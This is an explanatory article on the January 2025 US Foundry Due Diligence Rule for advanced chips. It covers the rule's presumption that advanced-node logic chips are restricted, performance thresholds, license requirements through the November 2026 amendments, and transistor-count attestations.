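# The January 2025 US Foundry Due Diligence Rule

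## How US chip controls reach foundries, and why BIS wrote the rule

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule is a US export control regulation for companies that manufacture and package advanced computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published it on January 16, 2025 as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It amends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial and dual-use goods. Since 2022 those regulations have restricted sales of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, but a manufacturer often had little more than its customer's word on whether a given chip was one of them. Under the 2025 rule, a manufacturer or packager must treat every advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip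 unless a party that the US government trusts vouches for it. Companies had to comply from January 31, 2025, and BIS amended the rule in February 2025, in April 2026 and on November 19, 2026.

### Designers, foundries and packagers

Few companies make an advanced chip from start to finish. A designer, such as Nvidia, Qualcomm or Apple, designs the circuit and sends a foundry a file describing the shapes to print in each layer. The rule's term for a foundry is "front-end fabricator", which BIS defines as the company that builds up the circuits on a wafer by photolithography, etching, deposition and similar steps. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest foundry. Each wafer yields many pieces of silicon, called dies. A packager, or OSAT (for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test"), then mounts one or more dies in a package, wires them together and tests the finished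 part. Amkor and ASE specialize in this work, but TSMC also packages chips, and Intel designs, manufactures and packages its own.

Packaging is important for AI chips because the package usually holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor, and may hold several processor dies that work as one. A foundry that ships bare dies to another company for packaging may never see the finished product.

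The foundry knows which manufacturing process, or node, it used and how large the die is, but it does not automatically know how much computing the die can do. That depends on how many arithmetic units the designer put there, how fast they run and which number formats they handle. The design file contains much of this information in the form of geometry, but BIS concedes that performance is hard to judge from it.

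### The chips at issue

Export controls attach to numbered entries on a control list. The entry for the most capable AI chips is 3A090.a, and a chip falls under it if it has either

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The formula for TPP is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of the multiply-accumulate step D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. The bit length is that of the largest number going into the multiplication. The 2 is there because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the speed printed on a datasheet normally includes it already. BIS gives the example of a chip with a datasheet figure of 300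 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. Its MacTOPS is 150, its TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, and it lands exactly on the threshold.

If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value calculated for any of them. The calculation excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon, as they do in nearly all chips at the 16/14 nanometer node and below. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 reaches the density limit if its die measures about 270 square millimeters or less. The density test therefore covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in quantity in place of one large one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added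 the test in October 2023. According to its summary of the change, BIS had learned that chips outside its 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, so it rewrote the parameters and dropped "interconnect bandwidth", the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Entry 3A090.a excludes a chip that its maker neither designed nor markets for data centers, unless the chip's TPP reaches 4,800.

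A foundry can measure the area in this calculation for itself. For the TPP it has to ask the designer.

### How US rules reach a foundry abroad

US export controls can apply to a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a customer in Singapore, even if the chip never enters the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9 of the EAR, a foreign-made chip is subject to those controls if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. BIS holds that nobody can produce advanced-node chips without US technology, software and tools, and that the rule therefore covers the output of every leading foundry. The EAR govern a covered chip's "reexport" from one foreign country to another and its transfer within a country. The rule's geographic reach for advanced computing chips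 has grown from China and Macau in 2022 to the whole world. In November 2026, BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, but kept that reach (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The EAR sort destinations into lettered country groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* put their number at 22 in October 2023. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is listed separately, which is why the phrase "Macau or Country Group D:5" recurs. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries of concern for national security and missile technology, respectively. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes groups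 A:1 and A:5 as close US allies. Taiwan is in neither group, so BIS names it separately when it wants to give Taiwanese companies the same treatment.

For many purposes, BIS considers not only a company's location but also where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended this test to sales of advanced chips because Chinese companies could otherwise set up data centers in third countries and train their models there.

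### Red Flag 19

Until 2025 BIS relied on foundries to spot suspicious orders. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an exporter that sees no "red flags" in a transaction may rely on what the customer has told it and has no duty to "go behind" those statements, unless the EAR expressly impose one. If there is a red flag, the exporter must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. If the answers do not resolve the concern, it should drop the transaction or take it to BIS, for example by applying for a license. BIS usually treats "self-blinding", or avoiding unfavorable facts, as an aggravating factor.

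In October 2023 BIS added five red flags for chip-related trade, including number 19, which is for foundries. It arises when a foundry has "knowledge" that it is producing a chip or assembly for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and that the product will incorporate both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS considered such an order highly likely to need a license, whatever the customer said about the chip's performance. The foundry could clear the flag by establishing that the product fell outside the controlled parameters, and BIS encouraged foundries to try this before applying for a license. To count transistors, a foundry could multiply its process's transistor density by the die's area, or run verification tools on the design file. If it knew that several chiplets (small dies meant to share a package) would go into one product, it had to add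 up the transistors on the chiplets it made itself, but could leave out any chiplets from another foundry.

Fifteen months later BIS judged that this was not enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can meet the 3A090 thresholds, and the flag gave foundries no guidance on orders below that count. Dishonest customers could also design around the published number. BIS described a customer ordering a die with just under 50 billion transistors, then hiring a packager to build it into a part that exceeds the performance limits. The foundry would see nothing unusual about the die, and it would not see any high-bandwidth memory, because that is added during packaging. Allowing foundries to ignore other foundries' chiplets opened a similar gap.

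Keeping the chip at the foundry through packaging and testing did not fully solve the problem either. BIS understood that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analyzing a customer's confidential information, including the design file. The foundry might therefore have no right to study the document most likely to reveal a false description.

The knowledge requirement looks like the widest of the gaps, since exploiting it takes no engineering. BIS had stressed in 2023 that Red Flag 19 did not apply to a foundry that lacked knowledge of the facts that trigger it, and one of those facts is the customer's tie to Macau or a D:5 country. An order from a shell company in a third country, with no visible Chinese parent, would not trigger it. By January 2025, BIS was reporting persistent efforts to evade the controls through such intermediaries and shell companies.

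BIS decided to base the control on facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows the node immediately. The foundry and packager have to talk to each other to establish the transistor count, but they do not have to rely on the designer's honesty. These criteria are imprecise, because a chip can have many transistors without being an AI accelerator. BIS acknowledged that its broader license requirement could cover a "substantial number of low-risk transactions", so the rule needs ways out of the requirement and lists of trusted companies. BIS also left Red Flag 19 in the EAR, where the 50 billion figure remained in November 2025.

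### The Sophgo case

A case that became public in October 2024 made these worries concrete. Freifeld and Potkin, in *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, reported for Reuters that the research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, a multi-chip AI processor, and found a TSMC die inside. Washington had cut Huawei off from such chips in 2020. Two sources told Reuters that the die matched chips TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining equipment. TSMC alerted the US and Taiwanese authorities and stopped shipping to Sophgo. Reuters could not determine how the die ended up in the Huawei processor. Huawei said that it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rules, and Sophgo denied ever having had a business relationship with Huawei, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported.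 Because Sophgo was based in China and was not a shell company in a third country, the open questions under Red Flag 19 were the transistor count and the memory.

BIS answered the case partly by name. On the day it published the foundry rule it also issued *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which put 16 companies, 14 under China and two under Singapore, on the list of foreign parties that the US government regards as a threat to its security or foreign policy interests. Sophgo Technologies and a string of related companies are among them. BIS accused the 16 of helping to develop advanced computing chips for Chinese weapons and surveillance, of supplying Chinese public security bodies, and of posing a risk of diversion to Huawei. Anyone who wants to sell them an item subject to the EAR now needs a license, which BIS presumes it will deny, and the listing extends to certain foreign-made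 products, so it binds a foundry in Taiwan too. (BIS listed 11 other Chinese entities on the same day, as Baker McKenzie notes, for military AI research and lithography.)

An Entity List entry applies to a company that BIS has already identified. The foundry rule is meant for customers with misleading datasheets whom BIS has not yet identified. In the rule itself, BIS presented the measure as a response to companies that had asked for clearer guidance on how to confirm a chip's performance. In BIS's press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), Under Secretary Alan Estevez instead spoke of "holding foundries accountable for verifying that their chips are not being diverted". Both descriptions are fair, because the rule gives foundries a clearer test than Red Flag 19 did but no longer lets them rely on the assurances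 of a customer whom nobody has vetted.

Under the original rule, a foundry or packager could overcome the presumption in three ways. An approved or authorized designer could state that the chip falls below the 3A090.a limits. The foundry could itself state that the transistor count stays under a ceiling (30 billion at first), if it packaged the chip outside Macau and Group D:5. An approved packager could also make that statement about the transistor count. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, reduced these options for chip designers in certain countries.

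## The presumption that an advanced-node chip is restricted

The presumption is in Note 1 to control list entry 3A090.a. It applies when a foundry or packager wants to export, reexport or transfer an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit". The company must assume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and was "designed or marketed for datacenters". Unless it can overcome this presumption, it must follow every license requirement for a 3A090.a chip, regardless of what the chip can do. Paragraphs a to c of the note give three ways to overcome the presumption, and paragraph d restates the default.

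### Which chips and which companies

An applicable advanced logic integrated circuit, or advanced-node logic chip, is a logic chip that is made at the 16/14 nanometer node or below, or that uses a non-planar transistor architecture. Foundries choose their own node names, so BIS defines "16/14 nanometer" using a chart of node ranges in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast.

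The definition does not depend on a chip's performance, size or purpose. It therefore covers many chips in ordinary electronics, since the 16 and 14 nanometer nodes are about a decade old. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, names smartphone, television and automotive chips among those at risk. The definition does not cover memory chips. A similar-sounding term in the EAR, "advanced-node integrated circuits", also covers dense DRAM and flash memory with 128 or more layers, but BIS uses that term for other controls.

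The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers. In the preamble to the January 2025 rule, BIS describes foundries as manufacturers of chips "designed by another party". Its formal definition lacks that condition, so it is unclear whether a company that makes chips it designed itself counts as a foundry when it ships them. This hardly matters for Intel, because BIS lists it as an approved designer and Intel's own datasheet can overcome the presumption.

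Shipping a chip triggers the presumption, even if the chip stays in the same country. For example, a foundry in Taiwan that sends dies to a packager elsewhere in Taiwan is making an in-country transfer.

For a foundry abroad, the presumption also affects whether US rules cover the chip at all. One branch of the foreign direct product rule covers advanced computing items, which it identifies partly by their control list entries. A modest phone chip made in Taiwan would not normally match those entries. In January 2025, BIS added a note to that branch alerting foundries and packagers that the presumption applies there too, so they have to treat the phone chip as a 3A090.a item until they overcome the presumption.

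### Why the note mentions data centers

The second half of the presumption looks redundant until one recalls that 3A090.a has an exclusion for chips that are not meant for data centers and have a TPP below 4,800. That exclusion is in Note 2 to the same entry, and the January 2025 text produces these results for chips that reach the numerical thresholds:

| Chip's performance | Designed or marketed for data centers | Not designed or marketed for data centers |
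|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Under 3A090.a | Under 3A090.a, but two further license exceptions may apply |
| TPP of 1,600 to just under 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Under 3A090.a | Outside 3A090.a |

The assumption about data centers puts every presumed chip in the middle column. This rules out the exclusion in the bottom row and the two exceptions in the top row for powerful chips meant for other uses. Without it, a foundry could have accepted that a chip met the numerical thresholds and still shipped it, arguing that the chip was for phones or game consoles and that Note 2 excluded it.

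A foundry also cannot easily judge what a chip is for. It can measure a die, but marketing happens after the chip leaves the foundry, and a customer who would lie about performance would presumably also lie about the intended market.

### The burden of proof

Before 2025, a foundry could fill a chip order on the customer's word if there were no red flags. Under Note 1, the foundry must presume that the same chip is restricted. Paragraph d also bars foundries and packagers from relying on the end user or another party to the transaction to confirm a chip's classification, except in the three listed ways.

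The presumption can be overcome only with performance figures from a trusted designer (paragraph a) or a transistor count from the foundry or approved packager that packaged the chip (paragraphs b and c).

This presumption is stricter than an ordinary rebuttable one, which any good evidence can defeat. If a foundry tests a finished chip in its own laboratory and finds a TPP of 400, none of the three paragraphs provides for that measurement. The foundry might argue that the list is not exclusive, because the note says only that a company "can" overcome the presumption in these ways, and because paragraph d restricts reliance on other people's statements, not on a company's own tests. But BIS says in the preamble that the license requirement applies "unless" the company overcomes the presumption in one of the three ways, which favors the stricter reading.

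BIS built the presumption on facts that manufacturers can verify, but performance still defines 3A090.a and is what a trusted designer attests to. An unvetted customer's performance figures are no longer enough on their own. BIS relies on the transistor count instead, reasoning that a package below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip.

BIS did not expect this broad presumption to hold for most of the chips it covers. According to the preamble, designers in Taiwan and in country groups A:1 and A:5 account for the vast majority of foundries' revenues, and most of them could continue without a license under the original terms.

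### What the presumption leaves alone

Note 1 expressly exempts everyone other than the foundry and the packager from the presumption. A phone maker, a distributor or the designer classifies the chip in the usual way, by its actual performance and purpose. The same chip can therefore be presumptively restricted when the foundry ships it and an ordinary phone part when the designer resells it. If the chip meets the thresholds, a later seller still needs whatever license a 3A090.a chip requires.

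The presumption also does not apply to finished computers. BIS excludes items classified under the control list entries for computers and assemblies (4A003.z, 4A004.z, 4A005.z and 4A090), so a server manufacturer does not have to rebut the presumption for each processor on its boards. As a result, BIS describes the rule as "primarily limited" to a foundry's exports of chips to a designer or a packager.

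### A phone processor and an AI accelerator

Two invented chips, with round figures, show how the note works. The first is a phone processor made at a 3 nanometer node, with a single die of 110 square millimeters, about 22 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. Its processing units together can perform 50 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 50 × 8 = 400. This is far below 1,600, so the processor is not a 3A090.a chip.

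The foundry must presume that a phone chip made at an advanced node is restricted under 3A090.a. If Qualcomm designed the chip, the foundry can overcome the presumption because Qualcomm is an approved designer and its datasheet shows a total processing performance of 400. If the designer has no status under the rule, the original text still allowed the foundry to package the chip in Taiwan and attest that its 22 billion transistors are below the 30 billion limit. But if the customer wants bare dies sent to a packager that BIS has not approved, no one whose attestation the rule accepts can vouch for the finished package, and the foundry must apply the 3A090.a license rules.

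The second chip is an AI accelerator with one die of 800 square millimeters, 80 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory in the package. It performs 500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 8,000 and a performance density of 10. If its designer is approved, the datasheet shows that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. The foundry applies the same license rules that it would have applied without the presumption.

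The presumption matters when the designer is a shell company whose datasheet falsely gives a TPP of 1,200. Under the older approach, the foundry had to notice that something was wrong. Under Note 1, it can disregard the datasheet even if it suspects nothing, because the customer is not eligible to attest. The chip's count of 80 billion transistors rules out the other two ways of overcoming the presumption.

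Since then, the accelerator's treatment has changed little, but the phone processor's has changed considerably if its designer is Chinese. In a rule effective April 7, 2026, BIS (2026) restated the presumption and postponed a deadline for designers' applications. According to BIS's summary, the November 2026 rule reduces the ways to overcome the presumption for designers located in destinations subject to a license requirement for advanced AI chips. Morrison Foerster adds that the change affects designers who are neither approved nor authorized, and that whether it applies can also depend on where the designer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. A low transistor count may therefore no longer help the foundry. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless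 the customers obtain US licenses.

Some press coverage explains this differently. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) says that the November rule scrapped an exemption under which chipmakers could argue that a chip was for non-AI uses such as smartphones. That is hard to reconcile with the January 2025 text, which already required foundries and packagers to presume a data center purpose. BIS's summary of the November rule mentions fewer ways to overcome the presumption, but not a repeal of the exclusion in Note 2. More likely, foundries had been shipping phone chips on the basis of their transistor counts, and some Chinese designers have now lost that option.

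### Does overcoming the presumption settle the classification?

A third example is a chip smaller than the accelerator but built for the same market. It has 28 billion transistors on a 280-square-millimeter die, and its designer sells it for servers. It performs 210 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,680 and a performance density of 6.0. The chip meets the second test in 3A090.a, but because it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a foundry that packaged it in Taiwan could, under the original text, truthfully attest to the count and overcome the presumption. Would the foundry still need a license if it knew the chip's real performance figures from the designer's brochure?

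The wording of Note 1 suggests that a chip that meets the thresholds in 3A090.a would remain restricted even after the presumption is overcome. Under paragraphs b and c, the attestation overcomes "the presumption" that the chip is specified in 3A090.a. Neither paragraph reclassifies the chip or exempts it from the entry, and the thresholds contain no exception for chips with few transistors. Morrison Foerster likewise describes the three routes as ways to overcome a presumption about classification. On this reading, the presumption is a rule of evidence, and once it is overcome, the foundry is in the same position as any other exporter. It may rely on what it has been told if there are no red flags, but it may not ignore what it knows.

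The preamble supports this reading in one passage but makes it less clear in others. BIS explains that any of the three conditions would "enhance the credibility" of the customer's own statement about performance, which implies that the statement still has to be true. It also expects foundries to continue their technical checks on approved and authorized designers. But BIS promises "objective, bright-line rules", and in places it writes that a company overcomes the *license requirement*, as if a low transistor count were enough to settle the matter. A foundry could cite those phrases in its defense, but they seem a weak basis for shipping a chip that it knows to be controlled.

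Note 1 contains no safe harbor for a foundry that counted the transistors correctly, had no reason for suspicion and later learns that the chip was a 3A090.a item. The attestation is good evidence that the foundry acted reasonably, but the note does not make it conclusive.

The presumption concerns only paragraph 3A090.a, so overcoming it does not settle whether the chip falls under 3A090.b. That paragraph covers somewhat less capable data center chips, such as one with a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of 4. A foundry can usually determine this from the designer's datasheet too, because it gives both figures. A foundry that relies on a transistor count instead still has to establish by ordinary means that the chip is outside 3A090.b.

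### The faults in paragraph d

Paragraph d of the note is meant to cover chips that have no acceptable attestation. BIS explains in the preamble that a foundry must then presume a chip is restricted if it is destined for a package "exceeding" the applicable number of transistors, or if no acceptable party can confirm the number. However, in the regulation as published in January 2025, the first condition is that the transistor count "is below 30 billion transistors".

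Taken literally, this wording reverses the test. The phone processor, with 22 billion transistors, would fall under paragraph d's presumption, although paragraph b clears it because of that same count, while the accelerator, with a confirmed 80 billion, would escape the presumption. The higher limits for later years have the same defect, and under them the *absence* of high-bandwidth memory becomes a reason to treat a chip as an AI chip. The wording closely matches paragraphs b and c, including a stray "is" that breaks the sentence, so someone probably copied the conditions for overcoming the presumption into the sentence that imposes it.

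The problem with paragraph d has limited effect because the rest of the note works without it. The opening sentence already presumes that every advanced-node logic chip is restricted, so the presumption still covers the accelerator. Paragraph d also preserves the three ways of overcoming the presumption in paragraphs a to c, so the phone processor can still overcome it. The preamble is not part of the regulation, but it makes BIS's intention clear, and the literal reading would defeat the purpose of having a transistor limit.

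The other fault is that paragraph d omits authorized designers. Paragraph a accepts an attestation from an approved *or authorized* designer, but paragraph d imposes its presumption "in the absence of" an attestation by an approved designer. A Taiwanese start-up with authorized status and a 45-billion-transistor processor would satisfy paragraph a with an accurate datasheet, yet under the second sentence of paragraph d, read alone, the foundry would still have to presume that the chip is restricted. This time the corresponding passage of the preamble repeats the omission, which makes it harder to dismiss as a drafting slip. But BIS also states in the preamble, without qualification, that a foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is approved or authorized. Since paragraph d begins by making an exception for all three ways of overcoming the presumption, the better view is that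 the start-up's datasheet is enough.

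## Where a presumed chip needs a license

A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption needs a license only for some shipments. Under section 742.6 of the EAR, whether a shipment of 3A090.a items needs one depends on its destination and on where the companies involved, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered. BIS has changed the list of destinations twice since the start of 2025. Chinese companies faced a license requirement under every version, so the changes matter mostly to designers and packagers elsewhere.

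### A worldwide requirement from another rule

Before 2025, a 3A090.a chip needed a license for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. According to the law firm Cleary, the matching part of the foreign direct product rule excluded destinations that were also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of partner countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published the day before the foundry rule, extended the license requirement worldwide.

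The foundry rule has no destination list of its own. BIS explained in the preamble that Note 1 "works in conjunction with" the provision in section 742.6, so a presumed chip that nobody could vouch for needed a license "to or within any destination worldwide". A foundry in Taiwan would have needed one even to send such dies to a packager in the same city.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025. The foundry rule's compliance date was January 31, though shipments already on their way that day could go ahead under the old terms if they arrived by March 3. It was therefore uncertain whether the worldwide license requirement applied to presumed chips between January 31 and May 15.

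A mistake in the January version of the license table made it harder to work out where a presumed chip needs a license. The table, at the head of entry 3A090, shows which controls apply to which destinations. The row for the worldwide requirement read "RS applies to the entire entry, except 3A090.a", where RS stands for regional stability, the reason for the control. Taken literally, the row exempted the chips that the requirement was meant to cover and applied it to the less capable ones. BIS changed the wording to "RS applies to 3A090.a", effective February 11, 2025.

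The correction changed little, since section 742.6 already stated the requirement properly. BIS explained that chips under the presumption needed a license worldwide from January 31, while other 3A090.a chips still needed one only for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. So in the spring of 2025, a foundry that could not overcome the presumption needed a license to ship a phone processor to Japan, but a distributor could ship an actual AI accelerator there without one.

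### License Exceptions AIA and ACM

A license exception allows a company to ship a controlled item without applying for a license if it meets the conditions. The AI Diffusion Rule created two exceptions that were important for foundries.

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) covered shipments to companies in trusted destinations, if the company and its ultimate parent were also headquartered in one. Cleary lists 19 such destinations, including the United States, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and much of western Europe.

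License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) is available in more countries, but for fewer purposes. The recipient must be a private company that is located outside Macau and Country Group D:5 and has no headquarters or ultimate parent there. The chips must be for developing, producing or storing advanced computing items. For example, a foundry could use the exception to send accelerator dies to a packager.

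The foundry rule narrowed license exceptions AIA and ACM. Companies could use them for 3A090.a chips, and for certain encryption products that contain those chips, only if an approved or authorized designer had designed the item. BIS wanted to vet designers in advance rather than rely on foundries to detect diversion. The designer condition applies more broadly than the presumption because it covers every exporter. A distributor that classifies an accelerator by its actual performance still cannot ship it under ACM if the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

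Under the original rule, a designer's status made the designer's datasheet acceptable for a chip below the 3A090.a limits and let the foundry ship a chip above them under an exception. If the designer had no status, the foundry had neither option and had to apply for a license unless the transistor count overcame the presumption.

### From May 2025 to November 2026

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the EAR for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" in this period about whether parts of the rule were still valid. This was a particular problem for foundries, because the foundry rule was still in force and took its list of destinations from the AI Diffusion Rule.

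There is a good textual case that a presumed chip still needed a license for export to Japan or shipment within Taiwan after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The announcement did not repeal the regulation, and BIS had given presumed chips their own compliance date, which had already passed. BIS had also said in February that the requirement for them was worldwide. But the worldwide requirement was the AI Diffusion Rule's central provision, and when BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, it stated that the rule "has never been enforced", without making an exception for foundries. A cautious foundry would have applied the worldwide requirement, though it could reasonably have doubted that BIS would pursue a violation.

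It was also unclear whether the license exceptions survived. If the worldwide license requirement was still in force, a foundry needed License Exception ACM to send an approved designer's accelerator dies to a packager, but ACM also came from the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had also extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips worldwide. If that extension had lapsed too, a chip sent from Taiwan to Japan might not have been subject to US controls at all.

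None of this helped Chinese customers, because the license requirement for them was older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The country list of November 2026

The rule of November 19, 2026 settled the matter by replacing the worldwide requirement with a list. In its press release, BIS (2026) presented the rule as a measure on remote access to chips in foreign data centers and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI". A 3A090.a chip, presumed or real, now needs a license if it is going

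- to or within a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, as before the AI Diffusion Rule,
- to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or
- to or for a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS added the five named countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

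For these five countries, but not for the D groups, the requirement excludes chips destined for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. As Morrison Foerster reads it, the exclusion depends on the ultimate consignee or end user. It does not depend on who designed the chip. An American cloud company could therefore receive accelerators for its data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor would need one for the same chips.

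The same list, applied to the designer or its ultimate parent, determines when a foundry can no longer rely on a transistor count, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews. BIS has made the presumption harder to overcome in the places where it triggers a license requirement.

Elsewhere the presumption now has little effect. Suppose a German designer with no status under the rule orders a large processor, and the foundry ships the finished chips to Germany. The foundry may be unable to overcome the presumption, but it can still ship without a license because a 3A090.a chip generally doesn't need one for Germany. Under the original text, the foundry would have needed a license.

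A company still needs a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that its 3A090 chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million, or just over 1,500 of the 8,000-TPP accelerators in the earlier example. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. BIS expects foreign foundries, too, to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership as part of complying with this control.

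ACM survived the rescission, although Morrison Foerster reports that several of the AI Diffusion Rule's other exceptions did not. Whether or not AIA is still available, it would have little use, because none of its trusted destinations is on the new list. ACM has become more useful. The only destinations it excludes are Macau and Group D:5, so it can still cover accelerator dies shipped to a packager in Malaysia or Singapore if the designer is approved or authorized. Shipments already under way when the rule took effect also have a conditional 30-day grace period.

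### How BIS reviews applications for China

BIS normally reviews license applications for China, Macau and the other D:5 destinations under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses them unless the applicant gives it a reason not to. The same policy applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those destinations, even if they operate elsewhere.

On January 15, 2026, BIS relaxed this policy for some chips. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS decides case by case on exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The document gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the policy, and shipments to China and Macau may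 not exceed half of those to US customers for use in the United States. The applicant must also certify that the sales will not delay US orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US users. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

This policy can help foundry customers Nvidia and AMD sell finished chips in China, but it is of almost no use to a Chinese designer that wants a foundry to make its own chips. It covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports, "exports from abroad" and transfers within a country, so the presumption still applies to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan or Samsung makes in South Korea. Chips exported from a foundry in Arizona would avoid it, but they would be subject to the volume limit, which lets a designer send China at most half as many units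 of a chip as it has shipped to US customers. A designer that has shipped none to US customers may send none to China.

The policy is also, oddly, stricter on some Chinese companies' data centers abroad than on those in China. BIS may approve H200s for a company's data center in Shanghai after a case-by-case review, but it applies a presumption of denial to the same company's data center in Singapore.

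Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip companies were still using TSMC and Samsung to manufacture chips before the November rule. Samsung has since told some Chinese customers that it will pause deliveries of certain processors while it applies for US licenses. The January 2026 policy does not distinguish chips that are only presumed to fall under 3A090.a, so an application for a phone processor with a TPP of 400 faces the same presumption of denial as one for an AI accelerator. The low TPP is still probably the foundry's best argument, and the foundry can show BIS its own measurements in a license application.

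### Four shipments in December 2026

In the examples below, no party is on the Entity List, and the foundry has no reason to expect that the chip will be used in a data center serving Chinese companies. "No status" means the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

| Shipment | What decides the matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor dies for a Chinese designer, from a foundry in Taiwan to a packager in Taiwan | The chips are for a company with headquarters in a D:5 country, and a low transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption | License required, with a presumption of denial |
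| Finished processors from a foundry in South Korea to a Singaporean designer with no status, in Singapore | Singapore is on the November list, a low transistor count does not help, and ACM is closed to designers with no status | License required |
| AI accelerator dies designed by Nvidia, from a foundry in Taiwan to a private Malaysian packager in Malaysia | Malaysia is on the list, but Nvidia is an approved designer and the dies are for production | No application needed if the shipment meets the terms of ACM |
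| Large processors from a foundry in Taiwan to a German designer with no status, in Germany | The presumption stands, but Germany is not on the list | No license required |

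## How transistors are counted and where the threshold lies

If a chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, only a low transistor count can overcome the presumption. The foundry or approved packager that packaged the chip attests that the finished package contains fewer than a set number of transistors, originally 30 billion. Exact counts are hard to obtain, so the Bureau of Industry and Security prescribes how to approximate them.

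### The formula

For a single die,

approximate transistor count = transistor density × die area,

where the density is the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter. The attestation concerns the aggregated transistor count, which is the sum of these figures over every advanced-node logic die in the package.

Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter. A die of 250 square millimeters then counts as 25 billion transistors, and a package that contains only this die passes. A package with two such dies counts as 50 billion and fails. If the second die is instead made on a planar 28-nanometer process, the total stays at 25 billion however large that die is, because it is not an advanced-node logic chip. Memory dies add nothing either, though high-bandwidth memory can affect which limit applies.

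The count must be *below* the limit, so a package with exactly 30 billion transistors fails.

### Density times area

BIS allows two ways to count transistors. The simpler one, the density method, multiplies the transistor density of the process node by the area of the die. A foundry knows both figures, so it needs no information from its customer. BIS concedes that the result may be "significantly higher" than the true count, but reasons that if the estimate is below the threshold, the true count will be too.

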